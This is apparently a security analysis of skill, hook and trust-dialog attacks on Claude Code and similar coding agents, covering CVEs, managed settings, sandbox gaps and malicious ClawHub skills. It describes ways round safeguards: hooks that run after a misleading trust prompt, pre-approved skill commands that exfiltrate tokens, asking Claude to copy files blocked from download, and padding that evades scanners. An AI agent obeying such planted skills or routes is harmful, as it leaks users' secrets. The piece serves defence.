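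ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* rates the severity of the first flaw at 8.7 out of 10 and the second at 5.3. The lower score may understate the damage to a team, because Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key gave access to files that other developers had uploaded to the same workspace. Anthropic's service blocked them from downloading those files, so they asked Claude to make copies, which they could download.

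The third flaw is closest to the skill attacks because it worked after the user had agreed to trust the folder. A project's settings contained a hook that ran at the start of a session. According to the trust dialog, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission," so the researchers expected another prompt before the hook ran. Instead, the hook opened the calculator as soon as they clicked "Yes, proceed."

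Anthropic published a security advisory on 29 August 2025 and introduced a clearer warning, rather than saying that the user had consented. It evidently accepted at the time that answering yes to a misleading question was not sufficient consent.

That makes Utevsky's later complaint about the trust dialog more serious. Donenfeld and Vanunu write that the warning Anthropic added in response to their hook report explicitly mentioned commands from a project's MCP servers. Utevsky writes that the current dialog doesn't list what will start. If both accounts are right, Anthropic has since removed part of the warning it added to fix the hook flaw.

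### Where the line falls

Other CVE entries for Claude Code follow a similar pattern. *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw that let a repository pass as a folder the user had already trusted. Claude Code then ran the project's hooks immediately, without asking whether the user trusted it. The attacker had to know or guess the location of a trusted folder. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.84.

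Mint Security lists several more. In one, checking the installed version of the package manager Yarn could run an attacker's code before the user had given trust. Another covers eight ways to bypass the list of commands Claude Code may run without asking.

Anthropic seems to call something a vulnerability if it gets past a check that Anthropic says the product makes, such as the trust question or a permission rule, and a feature if the check works and the user or the settings allow the action. The dynamic context and hook attacks count as features by this test, because the user had the skill on disk and used it, and the harness did what Anthropic's documentation says it does.

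This rule is workable for deciding what to fix first, but it is a poor measure of danger, because a developer can lose a GitHub token to a stranger even when every check works. According to Check Point's timeline, Anthropic published both CVE entries itself. The CVE list therefore partly reflects Anthropic's own view of its product, and the lack of a CVE number doesn't independently show that a skill attack is acceptable.

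A repository can let Claude run a command without asking the user, either through the project's settings file or through a skill's allowed-tools setting. Permission in the settings file takes effect only after the user has trusted the folder. The allowed-tools setting doesn't require that trust, and Anthropic says Claude Code applies it even in an unattended run in a folder that nobody has ever trusted.

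(Anthropic's documentation previously described a project skill's pre-approvals as waiting for trust. It isn't clear whether the product changed or only the description.)

The difference probably matters little when a person opens a project in a terminal, since they have to answer the trust question anyway. It matters more for automated runs. Anthropic advises users to review the allowed-tools settings of a repository's skills before they run Claude Code there. This advice is hard to follow for a company that uses Claude Code to review changes proposed by strangers, because a person would have to check each change first.

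### What now happens to a command in a skill

Dynamic context commands run before Claude reads the skill. Both companies that attacked this feature wrote skills that approved the commands in advance. Anthropic now explains that what happens without that approval depends on the permission mode.

Outside auto mode, Claude Code checks such a command against the permission rules without showing a permission prompt. If the rules allow the command, Claude Code runs it. Otherwise it stops the whole skill, and none of the skill reaches Claude. A command that sends a token to a stranger should therefore fail unless the skill or a broad user rule allows it.

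In auto mode, when a skill contains a command that needs approval, Claude Code still loads the skill, with an instruction telling Claude to run the command first. Claude therefore reads the command before running it, and its attempt goes through the usual checks, including the classifier.

Auto mode could have stopped the modified Clawsights skill, since it probably ignores the skill's blanket approval for shell commands. But it might still allow a skill that approved only its own script.

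### Settings that would have helped

Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists many ways to restrict skills in Claude Code. All the controls in the table are off by default. "Administrators" here means people who control an organisation's managed settings, which they deliver through a file on each machine, device-management software or the claude.ai console. An employee's own settings files cannot override managed settings.

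| Control | Who can set it | What it would have stopped |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Turn off dynamic context commands | Anyone, but only an administrator's choice is certain to hold | The added commands in the Clawsights copy, and the theft by the project status checker |
| Turn off all hooks | Anyone, except that only administrators can turn off their own hooks | The health check that reported every tool call |
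| Allow only administrators' hooks | Administrators | The same health check, while keeping the organisation's own hooks |
| Ignore the pre-approvals in personal and project skills | Administrators | Evans's unprompted contact with an outside address |
| Load skills only from plugins, and plugins only from chosen marketplaces | Administrators | Any of these skills in a personal folder or cloned repository |
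| Run shell commands in a sandbox with a short list of permitted addresses | Anyone, and administrators can make it compulsory | The slide skill's upload, and Cherny's download on a Mac or Linux machine |
| Limit which models a session can use | Anyone, and administrators can enforce it | The switch to Haiku by Evans's skill and the health check |

The setting in the first row may not protect individual users, because Anthropic ranks a project's settings above the user's personal ones. If a user turns off dynamic context commands for all projects, a hostile repository might turn them back on. Claude Code applies the stricter value for a few security settings, but for this one Anthropic promises only that an administrator's choice will hold. A user could instead put the setting in the project's local settings file or on the command line, since both override the repository's shared file.

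Turning off all hooks also disables useful ones, such as a hook that blocks dangerous deletions, along with any custom status line. Allowing only administrators' hooks avoids some of this loss, but someone has to write and distribute the approved hooks.

The plugin restriction is the strictest. It stops Claude Code from loading skills from a personal folder, a project, an added directory or the user's claude.ai account. The only skills still allowed are those that come with Claude Code itself, from the administrators, from certain approved connections, or in a plugin from a marketplace on the list. Claude Code checks the list before it downloads anything.

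That would have blocked most of the demonstrations in Claude Code, but it depends on somebody choosing the marketplaces well. AIR's landing-page skill got into a popular collection with its harmless link, and a company that approved the collection would have approved the skill too. Employees would also lose the skills they had written for themselves until somebody packaged them as plugins.

### How much the sandbox settings cover

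Anthropic says that if the sandbox is turned on but cannot start, for example on native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without it. A separate setting makes Claude Code refuse to start instead. Cherny's test probably ran on Windows, so turning on the sandbox alone would not have helped her hypothetical victim.

By default, Claude can ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, even when the sandbox works. The user's permission mode and rules determine who approves the retry. Administrators can forbid these retries.

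Programs in the sandbox can also read most files on the computer by default, including those that hold passwords. Protection against theft therefore depends mainly on the network limits. Under the strictest limit, Claude Code refuses any address that isn't on the permitted list, without asking the user. But a project can normally add addresses to the user's list, so an attacker's repository might add the attacker's server. Administrators can prevent this by making their own list the only one that applies.

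Mint Security worried that the sandbox might not cover hooks or dynamic context commands. It was right about hooks, which Anthropic excludes from the sandbox. Anthropic says dynamic context commands run through the same tools as Claude's own shell commands, which suggests that the sandbox covers them on Mac and Linux, though Anthropic doesn't say so outright.

A newer option hides passwords and tokens from programs in the sandbox. The user lists each secret, and programs receive a placeholder instead. When a program sends a request to an address the user has approved for that secret, the sandbox's proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value. A GitHub token protected this way still works with GitHub, but a thief who obtained the placeholder could not use it.

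This could have protected the environment variables in Drumm's test, and perhaps the token in the Clawsights copy. Of Claude Code's settings, it also comes closest to Anthropic's own advice to keep keys out of Claude's reach. However, Claude Code protects only the secrets someone has listed, and the placeholder method needs an experimental feature that lets the proxy read encrypted traffic. Few developers are likely to set this up.

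According to Anthropic, the claude.ai console can't yet give different groups of employees different policies, and Cowork doesn't fetch the console's Claude Code settings when it runs on an employee's computer. Cowork normally reads the policies installed on the device instead, so a company that used only the console would leave its Cowork users without these restrictions.

### What repositories can no longer decide

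Anthropic has also reduced what a project's files can do, and these changes apply by default. Before version 2.1.257, a project's settings file could turn on the mode in which Claude Code runs everything without asking. Claude Code now ignores that setting unless it comes from the user or an administrator. If administrators require the sandbox, a repository can't exempt commands from it.

Claude Code 2.1.228 added similar protections for skills that come from a claude.ai account. It blocks their dynamic context commands on the user's machine. It also removes control characters from their descriptions and escapes angle brackets, so that a description can't imitate Claude Code's internal formatting. Claude Code also refuses skill names that contain certain invisible characters. These checks on names and descriptions don't cover Rehberger's attack, which hid its instructions in the body of the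 skill.

All this suggests that Anthropic no longer treats trusting a folder as permission for everything in it, despite what it told Utevsky. The allowed-tools setting is an odd exception.

### Other vendors

Codex also lets administrators enforce a policy. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* offers ready-made policy files for both products. Without such a policy, Codex still blocks network access by default, while Claude Code's sandbox stays off.

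Google's Gemini CLI at least lists a project's MCP servers when it asks whether to trust the project, and Cursor describes its guardrails as best-effort. Microsoft warns that it does not validate custom skills, which is similar to Anthropic's reply to Cherny, but Copilot Cowork's users are office workers who are less likely to be able to check a skill themselves.

OpenClaw, the open-source agent, runs its own skill marketplace, ClawHub, so it can remove a malicious listing, which these vendors cannot do when a skill comes from somewhere else. After researchers reported hundreds of malicious skills in early February 2026, ClawHub added screening by VirusTotal and ClawScan. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned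 the accounts behind them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help with the screening.

Users could still download one of the five skills in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had disclosed it in March. The skill put its malicious command at the start of a file and followed it with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files.

Another skill contained nothing that a malware scanner would look for. It gave advice on financial products and told the agent always to use the author's referral links, which the agent fetched from the author's website each time. The author could therefore change the recommendations at any time and earn a commission on them. A marketplace can delete such a skill after a complaint, but it first has to decide that biased advice is grounds for removal.

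### Are the defaults the vendor's responsibility?

Checkmarx's *Last Week in AppSec for 26. February 2026* (2026) describes toolmakers as constantly weighing which risks they should protect users from against which risks users accept for themselves. The vendors have a stronger case than the researchers sometimes allow. A coding agent that can't run code is useless. Teams put skills and settings in repositories so that colleagues don't have to configure anything, and every extra prompt makes people less likely to read the next one.

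The researchers answer that the vendor chooses what is on by default and what the user can see. Mint Security proposed showing users a skill's commands and asking them about its hooks. It also wanted the security settings in the frontmatter to be visible to the model and the sandbox to cover everything a skill can start.

Prompt fatigue is a good reason not to add prompts about commands and hooks, but vendors could make defaults safer without adding any. For example, Claude Code could ignore the pre-approvals in a repository's skills when it decides whether to run their dynamic context commands. Outside auto mode, this would have stopped the attacks by Datadog Security Labs and Mint Security before any data left the machine, unless the user's own rules allowed the commands.

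Some legitimate skills would also stop working. Anthropic gives the example of a skill that summarizes a proposed change and pre-approves the GitHub commands it needs. But a team could put the same permission in the project's settings file, where it would take effect for each developer once they trusted the folder. That seems a minor inconvenience, and administrators can already impose stricter limits on a whole company.

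Turning on the sandbox for everyone would be a bigger step. Docker, browsers, mobile simulators and other common tools run into trouble inside it, and Anthropic lists special settings for them. Developers who hit these problems might turn the sandbox off, and native Windows users would get no protection from it. But Codex restricts network access by default and lets users open it up, so Anthropic's default is a choice about convenience, not a requirement for coding agents.
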